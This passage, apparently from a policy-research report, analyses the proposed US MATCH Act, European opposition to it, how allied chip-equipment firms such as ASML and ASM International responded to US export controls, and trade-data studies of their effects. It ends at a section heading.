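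"Servicing" includes installation, repair, calibration, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting. A factory can keep using the machines it already has after a ban on new sales, but a ban on servicing would gradually make them less useful because they need spare parts and regular adjustment.

The bill's countrywide ban exempts existing factories owned by companies from outside China and the other countries of concern. An immersion machine could therefore go to Samsung's plant in Xi'an, but not to a nearby Chinese-owned plant that makes chips for cars. Access to a machine with ordinary civilian uses would depend on the factory owner's nationality, as one would expect if the aim were decoupling. The bill is still far from a complete break, because many simpler tools could go to Chinese factories outside the listed groups, and it would not stop anyone from buying Chinese chips.

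The timetable runs from the day the bill becomes law.

| Time after enactment | What US officials must do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Start talks with allied governments |
| 60 days | Give Congress a list of the equipment and factories |
| 90 days | Tell Congress which allies have not yet acted |
| 150 days | Certify that all allies have matching controls, or name those that do not and extend US controls to their exports |
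| Up to 240 days | Meet the same deadline, if they have used a one-time waiver |
| 5 years | Nothing further, because the Act expires |

A summary from the Office of Rep. Maggie Goodlander, *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, says Washington would act alone if allies could not "demonstrate progress" within 150 days. The bill is stricter, because progress can only help an ally qualify for the waiver, which also requires the agreement of the secretaries of defence and energy. In 2023, Japan took almost six months from the January understanding to put its rules into force and the Netherlands took about seven, so both would have missed the 150-day deadline.

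If an ally failed to act, US officials could claim authority over whole machines or restrict what foreign companies do with essential American components. The second method would give Washington strong leverage over ASML, which makes light sources in San Diego. If the ally later adopted matching controls, US officials could lift theirs.

### The case for closing the gaps

The bill's sponsors argue that companies in allied countries sell China equipment that American companies may not. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says Chinese chipmakers have imported hundreds of older DUV machines and used multi-patterning to make advanced processors with them. In a statement published by Senate Democrats, Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, called the current controls "a patchwork of entity-based restrictions" that Beijing evades through front companies. He also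 complained that US rules are stricter than those of close allies, which "puts American companies last".

The security argument for a countrywide ban is fairly strong. A factory can buy an immersion lithography machine to make 28-nanometre chips and later use it to make much finer ones, and foreign inspectors would struggle to find out. With a countrywide ban, governments don't have to guess which buyers are telling the truth about how they will use the machines, but the ban also stops sales to the honest ones.

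The strength of the argument about fair competition depends on the tool. No American company makes lithography machines that compete with ASML's, so ASML's sales to China take no business from American companies. But Tokyo Electron competes directly with Applied Materials and Lam Research in etching and deposition tools. If only the United States bans exports of these tools to China, the American company may lose the sale and the Chinese factory may get a similar tool from Japan.

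Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, called the EU's controls "effective" and said there was "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026). He and FDD Action may both be right, because leakage usually means that goods reach a buyer whom the rules forbid, while FDD Action mostly objects to sales that the Dutch and Japanese rules allowed. They disagree about how much those rules should forbid.

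### The objections of the Dutch and other Europeans

The Dutch government's main objection is that the bill would override its decisions. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in May that the Netherlands had raised objections with Congress and the US government, "particularly regarding the extraterritorial aspects", the South China Morning Post reported. A Dutch minister repeated the message in person in June, at a meeting with Lutnick and lawmakers described in Sterling and Alper's *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*. In November the government formally rejected the bill, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). It told POLITICO that such extraterritorial reach was unacceptable between partners, according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026).

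Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed Dutch opposition to the bill at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which relays a POLITICO report. Several ministers raised the bill with the US trade representative, who took part by video. Šefčovič said afterwards that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and offered closer co-ordination on an equal footing. Germany also has an industrial interest, since the ASML suppliers Zeiss and Trumpf are German.

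Two days later the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" in Paris, and President Macron said Europe must show solidarity when a member faces economic pressure. In *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’*, an article in China's Global Times that draws on Reuters, Chen (2026) presents their remarks as a sign of a growing rift in the Western alliance. The quarrel is real, though Beijing has good reason to encourage that reading.

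The sovereignty argument is about who should decide whether immersion machines can be sold to China, not whether the sales are safe. In 2023 and 2024, the Dutch ended up adopting controls that Washington wanted, but they kept the power to approve individual sales. Under the MATCH Act, they would have to refuse the sales themselves, or Washington would refuse them.

CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* calls the idea of aligning allied regimes "politically ambitious and operationally ambiguous". Another practical objection is that Washington relies on allied customs officers and licensing officials to notice suspicious orders, and a government that feels coerced may help less. Foreign toolmakers would also have more reason to remove American parts from their machines, although with a zero limit and a rule that counts ordinary chips, they would have to remove nearly all of them.

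### The defence bill

The sponsors' best chance of passing the Act is to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that by July supporters were moving to add it and two other measures, on AI chip sales and chip security, and that Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico.

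IO+ reported on 8 December that Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, thought the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027. Later that day, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the defense bill text agreed by negotiators from the two chambers. It includes the MATCH Act, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) wrote in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote within days, and attributed the momentum behind the chip measures to the scandal over Jensen Huang and Megaspeed.

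As of 9 December the bill still needed final votes in both chambers. Sjoerdsma was due in Washington that day to argue against it. Even if the bill passes, it may not affect allies on schedule. The April text requires officials to issue the regulations and leaves them little discretion beyond the waiver, but the Trump administration has suspended other controls during trade talks with China. ASML's head of geopolitical affairs, Sebastian Reyn, told Dutch members of parliament that it was not certain the administration would carry out the Act, according to Nieuws.nl's *ASML en de Match Act* (2026).

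## How allied firms interpret the controls and what they do

Since October 2022, companies in allied countries have had to guess how US export controls will develop, as ASML must now do with the MATCH Act. A company that expects Washington to keep the list of restricted goods short and stable will keep selling everything else to China. One that expects the list to keep growing may leave China, run its Chinese business separately, or remove American parts from its products. If enough companies do these things, supply chains will separate even if Washington never wanted them to.

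### When it pays to remove American parts

Consider an invented European company that makes inspection machines for chip factories and expects to earn $200 million from Chinese customers over the next five years. No US rule covers its machines yet, but each contains an American sensor that could later bring the whole machine under US controls. A version with a European sensor would cost $50 million to design. On the simplest view, the company should go ahead if

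cost of redesign < chance of a later ban × earnings lost to the ban

Suppose a ban would cost an allied firm $200 million, and redesigning its product to replace an American sensor would cost $50 million. A manager who thinks Washington will keep its list short might put the chance of a ban at 5%. The expected loss is then $10 million, so the firm keeps the sensor. A manager who expects decoupling might put the chance at 60%, which raises the expected loss to $120 million and makes the redesign worthwhile. The expected loss equals the cost of the redesign when the chance of a ban is 25%.

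This assumes that a redesign would save the Chinese business, but the company's own government might impose the same ban, as the Dutch government has done with some of ASML's machines. Suppose the company sees a three-in-four chance that its government would follow Washington. The redesign then has only a one-in-four chance of helping, so even to the manager who expects decoupling it is worth $30 million, less than it costs. A company can therefore expect decoupling and still keep its American parts.

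Sales figures can mislead too. Chinese factories that fear a ban will order machines early, and a supplier that shares their fear has reason to deliver quickly. High sales to China are therefore consistent with a supplier expecting either a ban or continued trade.

### Turning down lawful business

The clearest cases of over-compliance come from the first weeks after the October 2022 rules. eeNews Europe's *Chip war turns to personnel* quotes a memo in which ASML's American managers told staff that the new restriction on US persons applied to certain services for "advanced fabs" (factories) in China. But they ordered ASML's US employees to stop serving, supplying or supporting any customer in China until the company had worked out which factories the rules covered. A spokeswoman confirmed the memo was genuine and called the order a precaution (Koc, 2022).

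A week later ASML sounded much calmer. BNN Bloomberg (2022) reported that the company expected the US measures to affect only about 5% of its order backlog and said it could still ship its less advanced machines to China from Europe.

ASM International, a separate Dutch company that makes deposition tools, refused all Chinese orders involving the restricted advanced technology to protect its American employees, according to van Gerven in *US export restrictions weigh heavily on ASMI's China sales*. On 25 October, ASM International (2022) estimated that, in a "conservative scenario", the rules would affect more than 40% of its sales in China. It also took the affected orders out of its backlog.

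On 28 November, after "extensive clarifications" and internal reviews, ASM International lowered its estimate of the share of its Chinese equipment sales it would lose to between 15% and 25%, and expected to restore some of the orders it had removed. These sales had made up 16% of its revenue that year, so the expected loss fell from over 6% of total revenue to between 2.4% and 4%. The estimate fell mostly because the company's understanding of the rules had changed. For a month, it had counted as lost sales worth at least 15% of its Chinese total that it later expected to keep.

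Such caution can make sense even for a company that thinks US aims are narrow. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an order would earn $5 million, but being caught breaking US law would cost the company $1 billion in fines and lost access to American parts. If there is a 1% chance that the order is illegal and BIS finds out, the expected penalty is $10 million and the company should refuse. If its lawyers can reduce that chance to 0.1%, the expected penalty falls to $1 million and it should accept. Unclear rules are enough to explain what both Dutch companies did.

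Van Gerven's *US export restrictions hit ASMI a little less than expected* reports that ASM International's chief executive, Benjamin Loh, told the *Financial Times* he did not expect the United States to ease the restrictions any time soon. He could expect worse rules even if he believed the present ones were narrower than he had feared.

Over-compliance may have outlasted the confusion of 2022. *Firm Responses to Economic Security* (Ito, Jinji and Naoi, 2026) combined a survey of Japanese manufacturers with data on the same firms. It found that firms were more likely to have tightened their export compliance, changed destinations or suspended exports if they handled controlled products, did a lot of research or depended heavily on China. These are correlations, and some of the suspended exports may have been illegal anyway, so the study can't show how much of the caution was excessive.

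### Selling up to the line

Once ASML understood the rules, it sold China nearly everything they allowed. When BIS tightened them in October 2023, ASML's *Statement regarding US government's export control regulations announcement* said the new rules would apply to a "limited number of fabs". The company expected no material effect on its results for that year or on its scenarios for 2025 and 2030. According to Bits&Chips (2023), it also told analysts that "a handful of fabs" could not buy its 1980 machine but that most Chinese customers could buy it without a licence.

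These statements show that ASML read the existing rules narrowly. They are weaker evidence of what it expected next, because its forecast covered only "these measures".

ASML's sales in China then grew. Chinese customers bought 41% of the systems it sold in 2024 and 33% in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*. ASML sold so much partly because the Dutch rules were narrower than the American ones, a difference that CSIS said left "substantial gaps". Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026) also attributes the boom in part to ASML's backlog of orders. Some customers were probably stocking up as well.

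ASML's finance chief said that the low end of its 2026 sales forecast reflected possible export restrictions and supply problems, according to Newsquawk's *ASML (ASML NA) CFO says low end of 2026 sales forecast range*. The company expected China to provide 20% of its sales and thought other regions could partly make up for any sales lost there. ASML seems to consider further restrictions a serious risk but doesn't yet appear to be planning to leave China.

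There is little direct evidence of what ASML's German suppliers believe about the controls. Zeiss, which makes the optics, is working with ASML to produce more DUV machines, but ASML says the extra demand comes from outside China, so the increase does not show confidence in the Chinese market. Trumpf makes lasers for EUV machines, which ASML has never been able to deliver to China, so a wider ban on DUV machines would hurt Trumpf less directly.

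### A separate business for China

Many companies stay in China but change how they operate. *Dealing with Decoupling from China* (Pieke and Hofman, 2024), a LeidenAsiaCentre report, is based on interviews with 60 companies from the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and Singapore about how they were responding to the prospect of decoupling. The most common strategy was to spread production and suppliers across other countries while making Chinese operations more self-sufficient, with local research, production and suppliers. Managers call the second part "China for China".

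This strategy makes investment figures hard to interpret. A company may build a laboratory in Shanghai because it expects closer ties, or so that its Chinese business can survive a break. Pieke and Hofman warn that a Chinese subsidiary might eventually find its foreign parent more of a liability than an asset and become fully independent.

American controls are only one reason companies split in this way. The European Chamber (2025), which represents European businesses in China, also blames Beijing's self-reliance policies and growing regulation in China and elsewhere. Some of its members have localised so thoroughly that they resemble Chinese companies "in all but name", partly to look like reliable partners to Chinese officials and customers. The chamber drew on surveys and interviews with 128 members between August and November 2024, according to Euronews (2025). It found that splitting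 raises costs and duplicates work. It also found that about as many companies were moving supply chains out of China as into it, and that both groups cited resilience as the reason.

South Korea's memory makers have had less choice. AMRO (2026), an economic research organisation for East and Southeast Asia, cites industry reports that SK hynix's factory in Wuxi, China, produces roughly 35–40% of the company's DRAM. AMRO says the controls limit how far South Korean companies can upgrade their Chinese plants, in effect dividing production by geography. If SK hynix has to install its newest equipment in South Korea, its Chinese factory will gradually specialise in older memory, however its managers interpret US aims.

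CSIS's *A Seismic Shift*, written soon after the October 2022 rules, reports that Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC saw their one-year licences as a "warning" rather than an "olive branch". SK hynix also indicated that it might sell its Chinese memory operations, though it kept them. CSIS's account is weak evidence of what the companies' managers believed, because it is second-hand and covers all three companies in a single sentence.

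Smaller South Korean chip companies were growing more pessimistic too. The Asia Business Daily's *Operating Rates of Korean Semiconductor Companies in China Plunge... Withdrawal Consideration Increases* describes a 2023 survey in which more than 40% of South Korean chip companies in China could not run even 60% of their facilities. A year earlier, companies had generally planned to stay, but now they were considering leaving or shrinking. The reasons the survey gave for withdrawal included stronger competition and rising costs as well as disputes between the United States and China, and low operating rates would be a good reason to leave even without export controls.

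### Taking American technology out of products

CSIS's *Designing Out U.S. Technology* distinguishes two ways of avoiding American controls. Designing out means finding another source for an American technology, such as using a European sensor in place of an American one. Designing around means developing a different technology that makes the American one unnecessary.

Companies have warned for years that the controls could push firms away from American technology. CEPA, a Washington think tank, quotes European and American technology associations as saying that the reach of US rules creates "incentives to avoid US technology", and sometimes to avoid hiring Americans. ASM International's fears for its American staff show how the incentive to avoid hiring Americans could arise, since in 2022 an engineer's nationality could determine which customers they were allowed to help.

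*Can the EU hold back the great tech decoupling?* (2024), a paper from the London think tank CER, says the United States feared that European chip firms would stop using American inputs if it imposed controls on them directly. The United States therefore needed European governments to cooperate.

The usual precedent is the restrictions the United States placed on satellite technology exports in the late 1990s. American companies then earned more than 60% of the industry's worldwide revenue. By 2005 their share was 41%, according to CEPA, and other countries had found alternative suppliers. The restrictions may not explain the whole drop, but they gave customers a reason to buy elsewhere.

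American technology is harder to remove from a chipmaking machine. ASML would have to replace the light sources it makes in San Diego, along with many smaller parts, and the direct product rule might still apply to parts made with American tools. ASML would also still need a Dutch licence for its better DUV machines. In this situation, redesign wasn't worthwhile even for the pessimistic manager.

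Exemptions also weaken the incentive to design out American parts. CEPA says that when Washington exempted allies from some of its direct product rules on Russia, European companies had more reason to keep using those parts. The December 2024 exemption for toolmakers in 33 countries should have a similar effect. South Korean toolmakers are not exempt, so they have more to gain from replacing American parts.

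There is little evidence that allied chip companies are doing this. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* describes a slow decline in the American share of the market for chip-design tools and names South Korea among the countries strengthening their own. But the paper is mainly about China, and South Korea could want a design-software industry for ordinary commercial reasons.

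Dutch companies provide a clearer example, though it concerns cloud services. In *How Dutch companies deal with economic security*, Okano-Heijmans, van der Laan and Houtkamp (2025) asked companies which geopolitical events had led them to take extra measures. The most common reply was that they were looking into, or investing in, European alternatives to American cloud services. These companies were de-risking by trying to depend less on the United States, not trying to keep selling restricted goods to China.

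Some Japanese firms may instead be under pressure to drop Chinese suppliers. Ito and colleagues found that Japanese firms near the start of supply chains were more likely to change foreign suppliers if they exported a lot to North America, which the researchers think may be because customers' demands are being passed up the chain. If the dropped suppliers were Chinese, these firms were separating supply chains to keep access to the American market, without designing out American technology.

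### Did allied firms come to fear exclusion from China?

Allied companies' fear that Washington would shut them out of China altogether is older than the controls. This does not fit well with a common account, in which they first saw the controls as narrow and only later came to fear exclusion. A January 2021 survey of 120 European companies in China found deep concern about decoupling, with some predicting a "death knell" for their operations there, according to Wu, in *Decoupling could be 'death knell' for European firms in China*. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, warned the same year that export controls would push China to make its own machines, and he thought the market for Western suppliers would be gone within 15 years.

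ASML's view of the rules changed several times. It issued its broadest order to staff in response to the October 2022 rules, but within days it expected only limited damage. It was still calm in late 2023. By May 2024, CER reports, it was dismayed by an American proposal to limit the servicing of machines it had already sold. The MATCH Act would go much further. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), it puts up to $9 billion of the company's Chinese sales at risk. The common account is therefore roughly right for ASML after 2023, but it omits the company's earlier alarm.

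Surveys could show whether other companies followed the same path, but most of their questions are broad. Despite its title, the Institute of Geoeconomics' *Survey Results of 100 Japanese Companies on Economic Security 2025* (2026) covers 77 companies and research institutions. For South Korea, The Asia Business Daily's *US-China Trade War Impact* reports on a Korea International Trade Association survey of exporters. Bloomberg's *EU Firms Warm to China Even as Tensions Spiral Over Export Surge* (2026) reports the latest results of the European Chamber's yearly survey.

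| Respondents | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 77 Japanese companies and institutions, November 2025 to January 2026 | Has the US–China conflict affected your business "in any way"? | 76.6% yes |
| The 67 of them that operate in China | Do you aim to change China's share of your sales in the medium to long term? | 14.9% aim to raise it and 28.4% to keep it; no more than 6% aim to cut it |
| 72 Dutch companies in key technologies and vital services, May to July 2025 | Which parts of your business are vulnerable, and where have you taken measures? | Supply chains: 61% see a risk, 38% have acted |
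| 740 South Korean exporters, February to March 2025 | How serious is the supply-chain crisis caused by US trade sanctions, and by China's raw-material controls? | Serious: 79.6% for US sanctions, 42.4% for Chinese controls |
| European companies in China, 2026 | Are you optimistic about your industry's growth there over the next two years? | 35% yes, up from 29% in 2025 |

Japanese companies do report growing trouble. In late 2021, 60.8% of respondents to an earlier survey in the series said tensions between Washington and Beijing had affected their business (The Japan Times, 2022), but the question covered everything from tariffs to Chinese retaliation. China's own export controls account for part of the trouble, since the share of companies citing them rose from 20.3% to 42.9% in the latest year.

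Few Japanese companies seem to be preparing to leave China. The share that aimed to raise China's part of their sales fell from 22.9% to 14.9% in a year, while the share that wanted to keep it steady rose by about five points. The Institute of Geoeconomics calls this a wait-and-see stance. A company convinced it would soon be shut out would presumably want to depend less on China in the meantime, although a company might expect to lose Chinese sales without aiming to.

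The Japanese survey also provides some evidence against a broad behind-the-scenes campaign by officials to discourage ordinary trade. In it, 80.5% of companies said no government had ever sent them signals about dealing with sanctioned companies. The evidence is limited because the question did not cover pressure over unsanctioned customers.

South Korean exporters are more worried about Washington than about Beijing. But the association's survey used the loose term "trade sanctions" and took place early in President Trump's second term, when tariffs were a widespread concern, so the answers may partly reflect tariffs rather than export controls. More than half of the exporters had no plan for supply-chain disruptions, so their worry had led to little action. Companies that already operate in China may be closer to a decision. In a survey published in January 2026, 32.4% of South Korean companies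 there were considering leaving, relocating or downsizing within five years, according to The Asia Business Daily's *32% of Korean Companies in China Consider Withdrawal, Relocation, or Downsizing*.

The share of European companies in China that are optimistic rose from a record low of 29% in 2025 to 35%. That is still low, but the rise doesn't fit well with a steadily growing fear of exclusion. Some companies now see China as the more reliable partner because Trump's tariffs and trade deals keep changing, according to The Star's *European firms need to abandon overreliance on China and US* (2025). The survey also no longer includes companies that gave up on China, and those that remain have the most reason to be hopeful.

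All these surveys mix chip companies with many others. Only three of the 77 Japanese respondents class themselves as semiconductor businesses. Tokyo Electron took part, but the results do not show how individual companies answered, and there is little other direct evidence of how Tokyo Electron interprets American aims. An earlier paper by Clingendael (2024), the Dutch institute behind the 2025 survey, drew on conversations with ten Dutch companies and business organisations. It found that export controls mainly affected technology companies, while far more businesses faced unfair Chinese competition and American industrial policy. A national average can therefore show little concern even when a few toolmakers are very worried.

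### Do the companies mean what they say?

Companies that sell to China have a reason to exaggerate the danger of decoupling, because the warning is also an argument against restricting their sales. Wennink's prediction fits this explanation well, since he was arguing against controls that would hurt ASML and set the date far enough ahead that nobody could soon prove him wrong. He also overstated the controls' role in creating ambitions that China already had, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*.

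The $9 billion figure for the MATCH Act also deserves some caution. IO+ takes it from critics of the bill and says people more often cite the $1 billion to $1.5 billion that ASML earns from servicing machines in China. The larger figure makes sense if the bill ends nearly all of ASML's Chinese business, and the smaller one if it ends only servicing.

Under decrees China issued this year, a foreign company that drops a contract because of another country's sanctions risks severe punishment, IO+ reports. A company that expects to obey an American ban therefore has good reason to complain about it publicly first, so that Chinese officials and customers will blame the US government.

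Companies' statements to investors are usually better evidence, because companies can face lawsuits for misleading them. ASML told investors in 2023 that the new rules would do little damage, and in 2026 that further restrictions might reduce its sales. Both messages are milder than Wennink's warning, though companies also have reasons to keep shareholders calm. The 2026 forecast suggests that ASML's concern about new restrictions is real.

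Costly decisions are even stronger evidence of how firms interpret the controls. ASM International gave up orders in 2022, probably not for show. Its refusals show that it feared breaking the law, but not that it thought the US government wanted to split the world economy. Building a separate Chinese business is also expensive, but Chinese regulation and self-reliance policies encourage it too, so it may not reflect how a company interprets the controls.

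The interviews by Pieke and Hofman come closest to showing what managers expect. Many worried less about the restrictions already in force than about what might follow, and they spoke of a possible war over Taiwan more than of any export rule. Managers at headquarters were also more pessimistic about investing in China than those in the Chinese offices. This pessimism was probably not just a lobbying position, since it was affecting the companies' own view of where to invest. However, the Dutch government funded the research, and Dutch, German and Japanese companies usually criticised their governments for siding with Washington, so some managers may have intended their answers for officials.

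A company's fear of a ban, even if sincere, is weak evidence of how it interprets Washington's aims. Managers at ASML could accept that BIS wants only to hold back advanced Chinese chips and still expect Congress to pass much broader restrictions. Neither the Japanese nor the Dutch survey reports a question about what the United States is trying to achieve.

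## What trade and supply-chain data show

Economists have studied the effects of export controls using databases of which companies supply which, and monthly customs figures on each country's exports. These records are more direct evidence of what has happened to trade than managers' worries, because a company that fears exclusion from China can go on selling there for years. Economists have found that American suppliers gave up more Chinese business than the law seems to have required, while European and Japanese toolmakers sold China far more than before.

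### American suppliers after a listing

In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) examined what American companies did after BIS restricted one of their Chinese customers. They collected additions to the Entity List and two related lists, one of military buyers and one of buyers whose use of American goods BIS had been unable to verify. They then matched the names with FactSet Revere, a commercial database of supplier relationships drawn from company filings, press releases and news reports, and identified 176 suppliers that were dealing with a Chinese company around the time BIS listed it.

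American exporters lose Chinese customers for many reasons, so the researchers compared each affected supplier with other exporters to China of similar size in the same industry. None of the comparison firms had yet had a customer listed.

BIS listed companies in many rounds over more than a decade, so the researchers used a "stacked" comparison. For each round, they built a separate dataset of affected suppliers and unaffected exporters, running from three years before the listing to three years after. They then combined the datasets and estimated one average effect, comparing suppliers only with exporters from the same dataset. If they had simply pooled all the years, a supplier that lost a customer in 2015 could have served as the benchmark for one that lost a customer in 2019, even though the first was still adjusting to its own loss.

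Their method, a Poisson regression, suits counts such as the number of customers a company drops in a year. It produces a coefficient β, which converts to a percentage change with the formula

100 × (e^β − 1)

When the researchers also match companies by their number of customers, affected suppliers' terminations of Chinese customers that BIS had not listed rose by about 75% relative to those of similar exporters (coefficient 0.557; e^0.557 ≈ 1.75). Without the extra matching, the rise is 50% (coefficient 0.408). This lower estimate is statistically weak, because if listings had no effect, chance would still produce a result at least this far from zero nearly one time in ten.

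Affected suppliers also signed up fewer new Chinese customers. The paper reports a fall of 60% to 68%, but this seems to be a mistake. The coefficients are −0.472 and −0.523, which convert to falls of 38% and 41% using exp(β) − 1. Leaving out the minus signs gives almost exactly the printed range.

These are large percentages of small numbers. Over the whole period, the average affected supplier dropped about 0.5 unlisted Chinese customers a year and gained about 1.2 new Chinese ones. Based on those averages, the listing of one customer led a supplier to drop roughly 0.4 more customers and gain roughly 0.5 fewer each year. The combined loss was a little less than one Chinese customer a year, for a company that had perhaps six.

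### Caution, or customers leaving?

Crosignani and colleagues suggest two reasons why suppliers would drop customers they could still legally serve. Suppliers could be liable if an unlisted customer passed the goods on to a listed one. Or they might take the listing as a "wake-up call" that more controls were coming. In the first case, suppliers are over-complying with current rules, and in the second they are responding to rules they expect Washington to add. It is not possible to tell from the number of terminations which motive mattered more.

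Some customers may have left by choice, since the database records when a relationship ended but not who ended it. A Chinese company that has just seen a competitor lose its American parts has good reason to look for another supplier. But if Chinese companies were leaving American suppliers in general, the unaffected exporters would have lost customers too, and the comparison would have cancelled this out. Customer departures can explain the result only if they were concentrated among suppliers that already had a listed customer. This could happen in a narrow line of business, but supplier caution more likely explains most of the gap.

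The reliance on public information is more troubling. After losing a customer to the Entity List, a company might stop naming its other Chinese customers in filings and press releases, and the database could then record continuing relationships as over. The researchers also left out 17 suppliers because the first listing of their customer was not the one that lowered their share price most. This favours cases where the listing did harm, although the researchers say that including these suppliers gives similar but noisier results.

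Some of the withdrawal may have been required by law. The data run to the third quarter of 2023, so the last year falls under the October 2022 rules, which restricted some sales to every Chinese buyer, although most of the listings came before those rules.

### No replacement customers

Crosignani and colleagues found that, in the three years after a listing, companies cut off from China did not turn to customers at home ("reshoring") or in friendly countries ("friendshoring"), as American officials often hope they will. Affected suppliers had about 13% fewer customers than similar exporters. The share of their customers in the European Union did not change significantly, nor did the combined share in South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and Australia. The American share rose by 8% to 10%, but only because the suppliers had fewer customers in total.

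The loss of Chinese customers is too small to explain the 13% fall. Chinese customers made up only 9.4% of the average affected supplier's customers, and that share fell by about a third, so most of the lost customers must have been outside China. The estimate for American customers is a fall of 9% to 11%, which the paper treats as no change because it is not statistically significant. Either the damage spread beyond China, or the affected suppliers were doing worse than their peers for reasons the comparison did not account for.

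Some independent evidence suggests that the damage from export controls can spread beyond the restricted trade. *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, examined the 2014 US controls on exports to Russia. The controls made firms less likely to send the restricted goods to Russia, and they also reduced affected firms' exports of other products and to other countries. One possible reason is that a company with less revenue has less to spend on finding buyers anywhere.

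### Japanese suppliers after the Huawei listing

Several studies look at what happened after the United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and, a year later, stopped foreign foundries from making advanced chips for it. Using monthly figures for 2017 to 2021, Hayakawa, Ito and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of the U.S.-China Conflict and the Strengthening of Export Controls*, found that the American restrictions on Huawei significantly reduced Japanese exports, while Japan's own export controls had no significant effect. Ando, Hayakawa and Kimura found a significant fall in Japan's exports of high-end chips to China after the listing, according to Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*. "High-end" must be a broad category here, because Japan did not export the cutting-edge chips that the American rule covered.

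*The ripple beyond borders*, by Hayakawa and Ito, compares 17 major Japanese suppliers to Huawei, and their affiliates, with similar Japanese companies between 2016 and 2021. The suppliers' exports to China fell in 2020, especially sales to companies outside their own corporate groups. Huawei's phones contained many Japanese parts that the rules did not restrict, but without advanced chips Huawei could be expected to build fewer phones and so need fewer of those parts.

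Even without being cautious, Huawei's suppliers could lose sales that the law still permits. A fall like this is easy to mistake for over-compliance, which also reduces lawful sales.

The damage to suppliers was limited. Those that did little research had recovered their sales to outside companies in China by 2021, perhaps because they could sell standard parts to other customers. Sales by research-heavy suppliers were still down, which Hayakawa and Ito attribute to the time it takes to adapt specialised parts for a new customer. The group's total sales held steady or rose, and its members sent more goods to their affiliates outside China.

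Jinji, Ito and Matsuura (2025), in *The impact of US export controls on firms’ export behavior*, found an even sharper contrast with the American suppliers. They used Japanese customs records to track exports to individual Chinese companies that the United States had listed by the end of 2022. Japanese firms sold much less to the listed companies, but those affected then sold more to unlisted Chinese companies and to countries aligned with the United States, whereas the American suppliers had done neither.

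One explanation is that US export controls cover everything shipped from the United States but only some Japanese goods, so a Japanese company takes less legal risk than an American one when it sells to an unlisted Chinese customer. Some of those customers may also have been buying on behalf of listed ones, in which case part of the apparent redirection was diversion. Customs records would not show this because they identify only the first recipient.

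### Exports of chips and chipmaking machines

All these studies concern controls on named buyers. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, economists at the European Commission's research centre, studied American rules that restrict a product for every buyer in China. They used monthly export data for the United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia from January 2017 to August 2024. The data cover 32 product codes: 17 for chipmaking equipment, 13 for chips and related parts, and two for wafers and chemicals. They examined four rounds of controls, in June 2020, August 2022, October 2022 and November 2023.

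The analysis compared exports in three ways at once: before and after a control, to China and to other countries, and for restricted and unrestricted products. For example, if European exports of a restricted machine to China grow to 2.4 times their old level, while exports of the same machine elsewhere grow to 1.2 times theirs, exports to China have doubled relative to exports elsewhere. If exports of unrestricted machines to China also rose relative to exports elsewhere, by a factor of 1.25, then dividing 2 by 1.25 gives 1.6, and the estimated effect of the control is a 60% increase.

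The table shows the results as percentages, converted with the same formula as before. "Weak" marks estimates that are significant only at the 10% level.

| Exporter | Change in equipment exports to China | Change in chip exports to China |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No significant change | −22% (weak) |
| EU | +139% | No significant change |
| Japan | +65% | −16% (weak) |
| Singapore | +94% | +37% |
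| South Korea | No significant change | No significant change |
| Malaysia | No significant change | No significant change |
| Taiwan | −38% | −26% |
| All except the United States | +66% | No significant change |

Equipment exports from countries other than the United States rose 66%, or about $11.45 billion a year, from their average before the controls. China's total equipment imports also rose, and in December 2023 they were nearly double their level a year earlier. The controls changed where China bought its machines without reducing the total.

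The fall in American chip exports is less certain. When Bonnet and colleagues look only at months with some trade, they find a larger and statistically stronger fall of 36%. But American and EU chip exports to China had been dropping since the second half of 2021, a year before the main controls, while their exports to other countries held up. The researchers checked third countries' exports for trends that began before the controls and found none, but they do not report the same check for American exports.

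The 22% also does not measure lost AI chip sales. TSMC makes NVIDIA's chips in Taiwan, so a chip shipped directly from there to China counts as a Taiwanese export. The 32 codes exclude servers, and each code mixes advanced chips with ordinary ones.

Bonnet and colleagues also express the changes as equivalent taxes. They assume that a 1% tax on exports reduces them by about 5%, so

equivalent tax = 21.6% ÷ 5 ≈ 4.3%

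By the same calculation, other countries' equipment exports rose by as much as a subsidy of about 13% would have raised them. The 4.3% tax figure is an average across broad categories in which most products remained legal, so it is a poor measure of the effect on the products that BIS restricted, such as the H100, whose sales the policy stopped.

Taiwan's falling chip exports are easier to explain than the European rise. TSMC needs an American licence to send advanced chips to China, and Bonnet and colleagues also cite Taiwan's close ties with American chip companies. The drop in Taiwanese equipment exports is harder to explain, since Taiwan is not a leading toolmaker.

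### Stockpiling before the Dutch and Japanese controls

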